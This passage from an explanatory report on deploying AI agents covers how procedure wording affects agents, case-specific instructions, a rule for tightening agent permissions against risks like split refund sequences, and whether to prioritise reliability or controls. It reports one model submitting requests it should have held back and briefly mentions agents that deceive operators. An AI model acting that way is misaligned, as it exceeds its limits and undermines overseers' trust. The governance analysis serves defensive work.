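The two extra tasks could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.75), but the instruction is easy to try. The refund agent could check the payment record before telling a customer that the money is on its way.

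Johnson and Naimi suggest that following a long procedure uses up some of the limited capacity a model needs for the task, so only models with capacity to spare can benefit. This idea fits the results for Qwen3.6, which did better with a shorter version of the procedure than with the full one. But it doesn't explain why GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, gained nothing on prior authorisation. The idea would be easier to test if researchers could measure spare capacity before seeing whether a procedure helped.

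The wording of a procedure can also cause mistakes. Johnson and Naimi's version told agents to drive each case to its correct final status, which seemed to encourage one model to submit requests it should have held back. Telling the model it could overrule a tool's recommendation made no difference. Rewriting the paragraph to present denying, waiting and escalating as equally complete outcomes raised the score on one task it had kept failing from 0 to 1. A refund agent told to "resolve every request" might be similarly biased towards paying.

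That result is a reason to test even small wording changes. IMDA gives prompt refinements as an example of minor changes that may need only a light review, but one paragraph changed this agent's decision.

Instructions specific to each case worked better than the general procedure on two of the three kinds of task. For each case, Johnson and Naimi gave Claude Opus 4.8 a description of what a complete answer should contain, based on the case's own policy and published standards but not the answer key. With these descriptions, the model passed 68% of prior authorisation tasks, compared with 40% under the general procedure, and 39% of utilisation management tasks, compared with 16%. In care management, it passed 40%, compared with 56% under the general procedure, though a change in the simulated patient makes that comparison less reliable.

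The researchers had refined the case-specific facts using failures on the same 25 prior authorisation tasks, so some of the gain could come from tuning to those tasks. To check, they froze the instructions and ran each task once more. The agent passed 68% of the tasks with the facts and 48% without them, up from 24% originally. This suggests that much of the improvement came from general advice. But the final run used the same tasks, and Johnson and Naimi agree that new ones would be a stronger test.

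### A rule for risks that nobody can see

Some proposals would adjust an agent's permissions continuously instead of in stages. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, would let an agent act only when

*S* ≥ *U* + *SB* + *RG* + ε.

*S* estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly from the available evidence. The terms on the right estimate risks that checking a single action would miss. *U* covers changes in the agent's behaviour, *SB* covers unequal treatment of different groups, and *RG* covers actions that look harmless individually but not in sequence. The last term, ε, is a safety margin.

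Suppose one customer receives five $90 refunds for the same order in a week. Each is below the refund agent's $100 limit, but the sequence would raise *RG* and could block the next payment. The system's automatic adjustments can only tighten the agent's limits, which would suit staged release because software could demote the agent immediately and people would decide when to promote it again.

Marín and Chaudhary provide software and explain how it should handle known types of failure, but they leave evaluation to later work, so there is no evidence yet of how many harmful actions the rule would stop or how many legitimate refunds it would block. They call the rule a design principle rather than a theorem, and say it might need more terms for risks such as an agent that deliberately deceives its operators.

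### Whether to raise reliability or governance first

The case for starting with governance is that some controls are quick to add and work whatever the agent does. A daily cap limits the loss from a runaway fault even if the agent doesn't improve. Logs and a named owner also let the organisation measure reliability in live use. An organisation that waits for a dependable agent before adding controls has to rely on its tests, and an agent with 3,000 clean trials could still have about five severe failures a week.

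The case for starting with reliability is that caps do little about ordinary mistakes. The agent's 150 daily errors cost far less than the cap, and reviewers would miss some of them. Reducing the errors to eight a day would cut their daily cost from $7,500 to $400, even without review. A cap or a rollback also can't easily contain some mistakes, such as bad medical advice that a patient has already followed.

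The disagreement is mostly about human review, which is expensive and becomes less effective when people have too much to check. The retailer should therefore add the cheap, automatic controls first: an owner, a separate credential, payment caps, logs and a working stop switch. It can then improve the agent in the sandbox, where mistakes do little harm and no approval team is needed, and add reviewers once the error rate is low enough for them to keep up.

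This order matters less for an agent that works only on disposable data, because its developers can improve it freely before deciding whether to connect it to anything. The retailer should restrict the access of an agent that already makes payments on the first day. If the agent's error rate still doesn't fall below 2%, staff should keep handling the refunds.
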